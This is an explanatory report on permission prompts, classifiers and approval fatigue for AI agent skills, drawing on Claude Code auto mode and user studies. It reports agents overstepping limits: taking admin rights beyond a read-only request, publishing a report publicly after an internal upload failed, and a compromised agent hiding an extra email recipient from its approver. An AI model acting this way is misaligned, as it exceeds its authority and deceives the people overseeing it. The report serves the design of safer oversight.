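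The last row is a problem for both versions. The redundancy minutes come from the right skill and folder, go to the right address and fall within the same session. *RuntimeTickets* describes a grant in which the host also fixes, before a run, who may receive data and how much the agent may send in total. With a limit of one upload, sending the planning minutes would have used up the permission, so the user would have seen a prompt before the redundancy minutes went out. They would also have seen one for the corrected title.

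## Confirming sensitive steps as they happen

Step confirmation lets the user take account of what each page says, which a limit on the number of uploads does not. The harness asks about one particular tool call. By the time `meeting-report` reaches its upload, the agent has read the notes, written the report and filled in the command, so the user can look at the finished page before deciding.

Few people would answer a prompt for each of the skill's 1,000 actions a year. Prompting only for uploads would produce 200 prompts a year, and including script runs would raise that to 400. Somebody therefore has to decide which steps are sensitive enough to interrupt the user.

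### What makes a step sensitive

A step is most obviously sensitive when nobody can undo it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access. Among the cases where it was clear whether the user recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, total or partial. A password leak can't be fully undone either, because the user can change the password but can't reverse what somebody did with it in the meantime.

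A step is also more sensitive if it affects other people, as when an agent sends an email or deletes a shared folder. Payments can cost real money within seconds. Credentials are sensitive because anyone who has one can take many further actions. Once data leaves the machine, the user no longer controls who reads it.

A harness can often detect these signs in the action itself, but it also needs the user's request to tell whether a step departs from the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, which might have been appropriate for a different request.

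Software practitioners use similar criteria. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115. The practitioners said their decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, its fit with the task, and the environment the agent was running in. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions, privileged access, use of sensitive data, and anything outside the intended scope. These are self-reports, and practitioners may be less careful when they actually approve actions.

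How sensitive an upload is depends on its contents and its destination. In March, an agent runs `teamsite publish` to share planning minutes with colleagues, most of whom attended the meeting. In June, it runs the same command to tell people they are losing their jobs. In another case, reported by Anthropic, only the destination changed. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A rule about destinations would catch that upload but not the layoff announcement.

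### Rules, levels and automated review

The simplest way to decide when to ask is a fixed rule. In Claude Code, this one makes every matching upload wait for the user:

```json
{ "permissions": { "ask": ["Bash(teamsite publish *)"] } }
```

The prompt appears even in auto mode. A fixed rule is predictable, but it matches the text of a command, and a different command can often have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in 52 of their 290 reports. The rule above would also produce prompts in March and June that differ only in the file name.

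Writing good rules in advance is difficult too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The policies participants wrote about which consequences to allow blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it.

Capability levels group actions by how much power they use, and SkillGuard's `confirm` setting works similarly on single capabilities. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) presents an authorization gateway with eight classes of effect: read, write, delete, send, pay, execute, network and administer. An administrator decides which classes need approval and can add triggers, such as a payment above a certain amount or a first-time recipient. Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode is a coarser version that lets the agent edit files in the working folder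 without asking, though an upload would normally still bring up a prompt. Levels need less upkeep than long lists of commands, but they put both of `meeting-report`'s uploads in the same class. The first-time-recipient trigger wouldn't help in June either, because the team site is no longer a new recipient by then.

The third approach is to have a model compare the proposed action with the request. In principle, the model can distinguish the two uploads because it can take the words on the page into account.

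### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

As Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out, each action in auto mode goes through these stages:

1. If one of the user's deny, ask or allow rules matches the action, that usually settles the matter. Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one permitting any Python command.
2. It allows file reads, and edits inside the working folder, with a few exceptions for protected files and for the first read outside that folder.
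3. It sends nearly everything else to a second model, the classifier, which allows or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

Of `meeting-report`'s five actions, only the script run and the upload would normally go to the classifier. A narrow allow rule for `teamsite publish` would let the upload skip the classifier too, unless the user turns on a setting that sends all shell commands for review.

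When Claude Code makes the classifier request itself, it includes the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's prose and the results of tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps hostile text in a web page or file from reaching the classifier directly.

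By default the classifier trusts only the working folder and the code repositories already connected to it, so it could block even the March upload until somebody lists the team site as trusted. One default rule, which closely fits the June case, blocks sending sensitive details to other people or shared systems unless the user has authorised those details for that recipient. But Anthropic also has the classifier generally accept data sent to a trusted site, so its decision in June is hard to predict. An organisation can make a block more likely by stating in the settings which audiences may see personnel files.

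The user can also give permission in conversation, but it has to be specific. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a repository's history, while a direct request to force-push a named branch does. Similarly, asking for minutes doesn't clearly authorise publishing them. An instruction such as "wait until I review" counts as a reason to block later actions, but unlike a deny rule, it can disappear when Claude Code summarises a long conversation.

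### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on three sets of actions, and its August announcement adds two more results.

| Test set | Type of error | Error rate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Harmful action allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful action allowed | 5.7% |
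| 1,053 dangerous commands in a coding study | Harmful action allowed | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Harmful action allowed | 7% |

At a rate of 0.4%, `meeting-report`'s 1,000 yearly actions would meet about four needless blocks, assuming office work resembles coding at Anthropic.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an honest skill that goes too far, but also the least precise. It is based on about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to an action it didn't cover. June is similar because the user did ask for minutes and had approved similar uploads before.

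Anthropic accepted part of the 17% miss rate in exchange for fewer false alarms. The classifier starts with a quick check that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about whatever that check flagged. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage removed nearly all of those false alarms but more than doubled the number of overreaching actions let through. The classifier's default model has since changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the current rates may be better.

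In the coding study, auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than paid testers did. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker because people choose their mode and may base that choice on the work. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through outside content succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without a classifier, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds.

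Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes a sensible combination at Nuro, a self-driving company, where engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright and let the classifier handle the rest. One engineer switches to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code, so that he can read each review before it goes out.

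### What a prompt has to show

When a harness does ask for approval, the user needs to know what they would be agreeing to. Zhong and colleagues found that an uninformative approval request contributed to 31 of their 290 reports. The user could see the command but couldn't tell what it would do to their files. In one example, a user asked Codex to change one word in a file, and the approval prompt showed a line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about that kind of editing command. In another example, the prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but doesn't show the code inside the script.

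The 31 reports show that a user can read a prompt carefully and still not know what it authorises. They don't show how often prompts mislead people, because nobody writes a public report about a prompt that worked. Many of the incidents also had several causes, so a clearer prompt might not have prevented the damage.

A more useful prompt for the June upload might look like this:

```
PUBLISH to the team site, "Minutes" section
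Who can read it:  all 14 members of the team
Page text:        "Three roles will close in September..."
If you say yes:   the page goes live at once; you can remove
                  it later, but people may have read it
You asked for:    minutes of this morning's meeting
```

The harness could fill in the page text and the request on its own. It would have to query the team site to find out who can read the page, and most harnesses have no information about a command beyond its text. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend showing whether an action is reversible, and separating what the agent is permitted to do from what the user meant it to do.

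### Binding the approval to the effect

Even a clear prompt fails if the agent writes it, or if something different runs afterwards. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects the user only under two conditions. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly the action that runs. Their system, ASU, works as follows:

1. The agent sends a tool call *q* to a gateway on a separate machine.
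2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, Δ = Canon(*q*), which includes every argument and recipient. It then computes a hash, *h* = H(Δ).
3. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway has generated from Δ. If the agent has added an explanation, the card puts it in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user agrees, the phone signs a message that includes *h* and a number that the system uses only once.
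5. The gateway runs the stored Δ. If the agent sends the call again with different arguments, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses.

In the paper's example of the display, a user wants a report emailed to their boss. A compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address and omits it from an otherwise accurate description of the email. Kodathala and colleagues showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they had only the agent's description but refused it when they had the card, which listed both recipients.

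Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% of the time when shown the agent's description and 98% of the time when shown the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%.

Binding protects against attacks that change or reuse an approval, which always succeeded when the approval covered a whole run and never succeeded against ASU. These attacks are a practical concern because in four of the eight agent frameworks where researchers could test this, something could alter an action after the user had approved it. The display protects against an agent that lies before the user approves. When the simulated approver compared the card with the task, false descriptions got harmful actions approved 54% of the time on a card the agent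 wrote and 3% of the time on ASU's card. When the approver believed the agent's explanation, ASU's card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation box.

The gateway would have to do more than hash the `teamsite publish` command, because the command names a file that could change between the approval and the upload. Δ would need to include the page's text, so that the page that goes live is the one the user read.

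Under ASU, the agent completed all 97 harmless tasks in the test with few prompts, averaging 0.75 per task (about 73 in total). But all the approvers were simulations or language models, so the result measures how often ASU prompts for approval and gives no evidence of how well people answer.

The researchers also had to assume how quickly approvers tire. Under their central assumption, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions with no prompts, 35% with a prompt for everything, and 31% with prompts only for amounts and new payees. The ranking changed under other assumptions, so the experiment can't show how many prompts are best.

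### When to ask within a task

A check can also come at a point where the user would save time by catching a mistake, whether or not the next step is dangerous. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that most followed the same routine. They confirmed the result, looked back through the steps for the first error, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest. The researchers turned this routine into a formula for the expected time to finish if the user last checked at step *i* and next checks at step *j*:

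*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(*i*, *j*) · *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) · [*R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time one check takes. *P*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that every step since the last check is correct, which is the product of the steps' success rates. The sum covers each place *m* where the first error could be. *F*(*m*) is the chance of finding it there, and *R*(*m*) is the time needed to find it, correct it and redo the work. *V* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given point. An algorithm works backwards from the last step and picks the checks that minimise the total.

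Confirming steps as they happen helps because errors accumulate. In the study's shopping task, the agent got each of the eight steps right 87.5% of the time, so it completed all eight correctly only about 34% of the time (0.875⁸).

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent at shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checks during the task cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and about 2% when the mistake came midway through, but they made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

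The study measured time, not safety. Its agents also made more mistakes than a good current one would, so the best schedule today would probably have fewer checks. The model also assumes that the agent can redo any step, which isn't true of an upload. Its final check comes after the last step, when the minutes would already be online. The researchers suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. For `meeting-report`, one check between writing the page and uploading it would help with both time and safety. If the agent had opened the wrong notes file, though, catching it at the first step would have saved the user more time.

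### Harm that a single prompt misses

Several harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result. A user might approve five short emails to the same supplier without noticing that together they reveal a confidential budget. ASU addresses this by keeping a running total of actions and spending. Its default policy allows five actions other than reads, or $200 of spending, in ten minutes, and then requires a new approval regardless of earlier grants. In the researchers' test, every attempt to get a payment through by splitting it into small parts succeeded without such a limit and failed with it. A total works well for money, but it can't detect that five acceptable paragraphs form an unacceptable document. A human or model reviewer with access to the earlier steps has a better chance of noticing.

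When a script such as `extract_items.py` hides many actions behind one command, it helps to ask for approval at a lower level. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that checks each file as a program tries to open it. If the script tried to read a private key, the user would see a prompt naming that file, whatever command had started the script.

YoloFS doesn't control network connections, but Claude Code's sandbox can. The agent lists the sites a command needs, the classifier reviews the list along with the command, and Claude Code then checks every connection against the list. Review is less detailed in Claude Code's Code Mode, where the classifier examines the agent's code once before it runs and doesn't review the individual tool calls inside it.

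Step confirmation helps much less when a skill influences the agent's reasoning. If that influence later leads to an email or a payment, a confirmation prompt generated from the action itself can still expose it. Auto mode also scans incoming text and adds a warning if it finds an attempt to hijack the agent. But the contract-review skill's instruction about automatic renewal looks like ordinary advice, so neither safeguard is likely to catch it.

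### Refusing near the end

A refusal can also leave a task half done. This does little harm in `meeting-report` because the upload comes last, so a user who refuses it still has a finished report. Suppose instead that the skill deleted last month's page before uploading the new one, with a separate prompt for each step. A user who allowed the deletion but refused the upload would leave the site with no minutes. The skill's author could avoid this by putting the upload first, or the harness could present both changes as one decision.

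For files, YoloFS removes most of the problem by holding back every change until the user accepts it. The agent can inspect what each command did and return to an earlier state, and the user can discard the whole session. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still have rejected the changes in the other three. YoloFS also matched the usual 99% success rate on 112 routine tasks with fewer interruptions. It can't hold back actions such as sending an email or publishing a page.

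Auto mode lets the agent continue after a block, with instructions to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal. The agent can often still finish the task, but looking for another way can cause problems, as it did when the agent whose internal upload had failed turned to a public website. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask for approval. Recent versions of Claude Code start such runs in manual mode and deny any action that needs approval and doesn't already have it, so a report prepared overnight could still be unpublished in the morning.

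## How people respond to approval requests

A step confirmation keeps the June minutes off the team site only if the user reads the prompt, understands it and refuses. If the user clicks "yes", that doesn't show whether they read or understood the prompt. The longest record of how people answer such requests comes from phones. Android first asked for permissions when a user installed an app and later switched to asking while the app was in use.

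### Android's install screens

Up to version 5.1, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether people used this list. In autumn 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users and met 25 others in person. Each of the 25 installed a coupon app on their own phone while describing their actions. The researchers didn't mention security, and once a participant had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

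In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions of the last app they installed. Of 24 people observed installing apps, almost the same share (four) looked at the permission list, while ten knew about it but ignored it and ten had never noticed it. Three of the ten who ignored it said they used to read it. Felt and colleagues suspected warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps displayed a permission warning.

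Even people who looked at the list often misunderstood it. The researchers asked each of the 25 to read aloud the permissions of an app they had recently used and explain them. On average, 39% of the explanations were correct. They then asked whether the app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, and nine people answered correctly, no better than guessing. To know that an app can't do something, a user has to notice that a permission is missing from the list, and Android had 134 permissions at the time. In the survey, only eight of 302 people correctly answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed.

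Five of the 25 participants paid attention to permissions at least some of the time and understood most of them. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect others by writing reviews. Of the 25, 22 consulted reviews before installing. An organisation that has a named owner review its skills relies on the same idea.

### Asking on first use

An install screen also can't show when an app will use a permission. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. Three-quarters of the requests came when participants had no sign that the app was running. The researchers later showed them screenshots from moments when an app had sought access to sensitive data, such as their location or text messages. Participants would have blocked 35% of 423 such requests,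 including 43% of those from apps in the background and 29% of those from apps they could see. The most common reason was that the request seemed irrelevant to what the app did.

Asking users to approve every request wasn't practical, because apps made potentially sensitive requests about once every 20 seconds. iOS and later versions of Android ask the user the first time an app requests a given kind of access, then reuse the answer. A user who shares their location with an app to find a nearby shop may therefore also be sharing it with advertisers the following week.

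*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) measured how well the reused answers matched what people wanted. For an average of 32 days, 131 people used phones that asked, about once a day, whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. Participants wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 requests. The researchers calculated how often each system would have given the answer the person wanted. Approval at installation allows every later request, so it was wrong whenever the person wanted to deny one. For ask-on-first-use, the researchers compared each person's first answer for an app and a permission with that person's later answers.

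| Median agreement with people's wishes | Approval at installation | Ask on first use |
| :- | :- | :- |
| All participants | 25% | 85% |
| "Defaulters" (53% of participants) | 6% | 93% |
| "Contextuals" (47% of participants) | 44% | 64% |

Much of the large overall improvement came from the Defaulters, who either allowed at least 90% of requests or denied at least 90%. One answer from a Defaulter predicts the rest well, no matter when the prompt appears. The Contextuals varied their answers with the circumstances, and their first answer failed to predict later ones more than a third of the time.

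The 60% figure probably overstates how much people would deny in practice. Participants were told that their answers wouldn't block anything, so they could refuse without breaking an app. The researchers also consider their accuracy figures for ask-on-first-use an upper bound, because Android's single prompt often appeared for a request that revealed no sensitive data. They propose training a model to predict each answer from the person's earlier decisions and the situation, and prompting only when the model is unsure. Their best version matched people's answers 96.8% of the time.

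Asking at a better moment didn't make the prompts easy to understand. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021) draws on 20 interviews, surveys of 1,559 people and the settings of 4,636 Android users. It reports several common misunderstandings of permissions under the newer system and notes that the prompts gave very little information. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) reports on 1,719 people in ten countries and regions who used a research app for 30 days. Many factors influenced whether they granted a request, including whether they had expected it.

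### Where the comparison with skills holds

Installing `meeting-report` in January is like accepting an Android install screen, since the user decides before knowing what the tasks will be. A lasting "allow" for `teamsite publish` is like ask-on-first-use, since the user answers with the planning minutes in mind and the harness reuses that answer for the redundancy minutes in June. The phone studies suggest that the reused answer is often wrong for someone who decides case by case.

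The comparison with Android is weaker for what users see. Android enforced its permission list, whereas most skills declare no permissions, so a skill's install screen usually gives the user less information. But a description such as "publishes meeting minutes" is easier to understand than Android's "read phone state and identity". A prompt to approve a shell command can be harder to understand than either.

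Phone users and agent users also have different reasons to refuse. Many of the phone requests came from apps that were not in use, and served purposes the user might not share. An agent asks during a task the user has just set, so more of its requests should be welcome. Refusing is also more disruptive, because it can stop the work. Phone users wanted to deny 60% of requests, but that figure alone is not a reason to expect the same rate from agent users.

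### What software practitioners report

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found runtime approval in 15 of 21 agent products as of April 2026. They argue that it gives strong protection in theory but burdens users so much that they stop reading the requests. This is a position paper, and they didn't test how users behave.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners and then surveyed 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests.

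| What influences the decision | Share of 107 respondents |
| :- | :- |
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant if the scope is clearly limited | 81.3% |
| More likely to grant if they trust the tool or its maker | 57.0% |
| Less likely to grant file deletion | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant if the request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
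| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant full administrator rights | 56.1% |

These are sensible criteria, but applying them requires reading the request. When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. Yet 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Some people may count a glance at the file name as close attention, or describe themselves as more careful than they are.

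Attention may not decline equally for every request. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they look more closely at unexpected ones. Someone could approve fifty file reads without much thought and still stop to check a deletion. This probably helps only a little with `meeting-report`, because although publishing changes something outside the user's machine, by June the user expects the upload prompt.

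The interviews suggest several reasons why people keep approving. One practitioner stopped caring because the agent kept asking for similar things. Another often approves without much thought when rushing to deliver work. A third complained that an agent loses its speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most ConLeash participants likewise clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% gave a better reason for relaxing, saying they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

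Any of these people could have produced the same record of clicks, so Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a harness stopped asking about uploads after 40 approvals in a row, it would be counting 40 clicks, some of them hurried, as a decision about the June minutes.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which eventually stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with what they had meant by refusing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

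### An experiment with written rules

People who tire of answering prompts could instead write rules in advance, while they have time to think. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

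One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight, and referred the other ten to the participant. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

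| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Written rules |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The written rules cut the number of prompts but blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved wasn't reliable either, because writing the rules took up part of it.

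The reviewing model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so every harmful action that went through in that group did so because a person approved it. The result provides little evidence about systems such as Claude Code's auto mode, which block actions on their own.

The written rules did badly partly because participants mostly declined to decide in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of those (67%). "Never" rules blocked another 31 actions, and "allow" rules let through the remaining 15.

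Choosing "ask" explains why the rules didn't help much, but not why the rule-writers did worse than people with no rules, who approved only 40% of the same seven actions. If the rule-writers had approved their 199 prompts at that rate, about 95 of their 245 actions would have gone through, or 39%. The whole difference between the groups therefore comes from how the rule-writers answered the prompts.

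Yan's experiment can't show why people who had written rules were more willing to approve. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the risk. Simple fatigue is a poor explanation, since the people who approved most often had seen fewer prompts. But two minutes of decisions is too short to reproduce the habits people form over months.

Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, so some of these approvals may have been reasonable. For example, all 31 rule-writers who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, as did most people in the other groups. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they would want the agent to do in several example cases. The rule-writers later saw prompts for 56 overreaching actions to which they had answered "never", and approved 24 of them.

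Participants risked no real money or data in the simulation, so real users may be more careful. Yan also recruited more people for the written-rules group after the random assignment, although the original participants alone showed a similar gap. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a permission system is protecting them.

### How often people accept Claude Code's prompts

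Products in daily use show much higher approval rates. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's account of building auto mode, and 97% according to the August 2026 announcement that made auto mode the default. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of prompt, so they don't establish a trend.

These rates also leave out actions that users have allowed to run without a prompt. Anthropic reported in August that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June, about half of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. So the 97% covers only the prompts left after many users had turned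 off the ones that annoyed them most.

Experienced users use automatic approval more than new users do. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval was the default at the time. Some of the rise may therefore come from people changing the settings to match a preference they already had. Those who stay for 750 sessions may also have been keener on automation from the start.

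Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News's report on the same study. This suggests that some of them have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in. That can be a reasonable way to supervise an agent editing files, but it works less well for an upload, which may finish before anyone interrupts.

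#### A dangerous command among the prompts

Approval rates don't show what people would do if an agent asked for something plainly harmful. Anthropic tested this in the same coding study it used to test auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for the study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the prompt did no damage.

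Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among people using agents. But even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command, so fatigue from that session's prompts can't be the main reason they missed it. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts after years of clicking through other dialogs, or they may not have understood the command.

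Ordinary users may do somewhat better than these results suggest. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose. People who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early, for instance by working faster. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product. Still, the true rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be considered reliable.

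### Three explanations for a high approval rate

A high approval rate can mean that most requests are fine, that people don't look at them, or that people look but can't tell what they are approving. The rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose a user of `meeting-report` gets 200 upload prompts a year and should refuse only the one in June. A perfectly attentive user would approve 99.5% of them, while a user who never reads the prompts would approve 100%.

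The same problem applies to Anthropic's figure of 97%. Let *b* be the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, *c* the chance that they refuse such a request, and *f* the chance that they refuse a harmless one. Then:

refusal rate = *b* · *c* + (1 − *b*) · *f*

Suppose users never refuse harmless requests, so that *f* is zero. A refusal rate of 3% then means that 3% of requests are bad if users catch every bad request, but about 22% are bad if they catch only 13.6% of them, as the testers did. If some refusals are just changes of mind, the share of bad requests could be far below either figure.

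Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This shows they are willing to say no, and fits the idea that they read plans more closely than commands. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger.

To test whether most approval requests are fine, researchers would need independent reviewers to judge a random sample of real requests, with access to the user's task and the full effect of each action. The reviewers would also need to ask some users what they had wanted, because users may welcome an action they didn't ask for.

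To find out whether people look at approval prompts, researchers can ask them what was on the screen a moment earlier, as Felt and colleagues did. They could also record how long each prompt stays open or track people's eyes. Another test is to plant a command that people should reject at a random position in the series of prompts. If people catch it far more often as the fifth prompt than as the sixtieth, fatigue probably explains the difference.

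Researchers have to make sure people are paying attention before they can test whether people understand what they are approving. Felt and colleagues had people read permissions aloud and explain them, and most of the explanations were still wrong. Researchers could run a similar test for agents by pausing the work, showing people the command and asking what it will do. They could also show some people the raw command and others a plain description of its effect. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions, and those asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% for the testers. But the two studies differed in so many other ways that this gap can't settle how much the wording matters.

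The evidence so far suggests that all three explanations are partly true. Most of an agent's requests are probably routine, practitioners admit to skimming, and some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information. The relative importance of these explanations matters because showing fewer prompts might restore a tired person's attention, but it wouldn't help someone who can't understand the command.

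None of these studies compares install approval with invocation approval of skills. The 2017 Android study comes closest, but it used one set of answers to calculate how two systems would have performed, and it concerned access to data on phones. A direct test would assign people at random to approve a skill such as `meeting-report` when installing it, each time the agent loads it, or before each upload. It would have to run long enough for participants to get used to the prompts before they encountered the redundancy minutes.

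## Weighing the approval points against one another

Over a year, `meeting-report` runs 200 times in 100 sessions and takes five actions each time. The number of approval prompts can range from one, if the harness requires approval only at install, to 1,000, if it requires approval for every action.

| When the harness asks | Prompts a year | What the user knows by then |
| :- | :- | :- |
| At installation | 1 | The description, and the files if they open them |
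| At the first load in each session | 100 | The description and the session's first request |
| At every load | 200 | The description and the current request |
| Before every upload | 200 | The finished page, the command and the destination |
| Before every action | 1,000 | Each command as it comes, and the finished page before the upload |

With one approval per session, half the uses run without a prompt. If the user had already published another meeting's minutes that morning in June, publishing the redundancy minutes would not trigger a prompt.

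Asking at every load produces as many prompts as asking before every upload, but a user asked before the upload can read the page. The one advantage of a load prompt is that it comes before the agent has done anything, including running `extract_items.py`, so refusing then saves some work and avoids whatever risk the script carries. For `meeting-report`, this seems a small gain compared with seeing the page.

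Approving every action takes little time. Participants in Yan's experiment who did so spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that pace, 200 prompts a year take 26 minutes and 1,000 take a little over two hours, though reading a full page of meeting minutes would take longer. The interruptions and loss of attention are probably a bigger problem than the time spent.

At installation, the user answers only once but has the least information. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, call this approval a standing authorisation. They asked 22 cybersecurity students to inspect three skills that had harmless scripts but risky instructions and settings. The students needed guidance to look beyond the code. Eleven of them answered surveys before and after the lesson and felt more confident by the end, but this doesn't show that they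 had become better at finding risks.

Some risks don't exist yet at the time of review. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by SafeDep researchers in which a skill's script downloads a harmful package version that the attacker publishes only after the review.

### A simple model

The share of harmful actions that an approval stops can be written as a product:

share stopped = *a* × *v* × *d*

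Here *a* is the share of harmful actions that the approval covers, *v* is the share of those actions whose harm is visible when the person decides, and *d* is the chance that the person then refuses. The inputs below are invented only to illustrate how the three quantities interact.

| Approval point | *a* | *v* | *d* | Share stopped |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Installation | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
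| Every action | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Sensitive steps only | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Approval at installation covers everything the skill will later lead to, but the files reveal less than half of the harm. The user isn't in a hurry at that point, so they reject most of the harm they can see. Prompts for every action reveal more of the harm, but the user has mostly stopped reading them. Prompts for only the sensitive steps miss the 30% of harmful actions that nobody classed as sensitive, but the user reads the remaining prompts more carefully.

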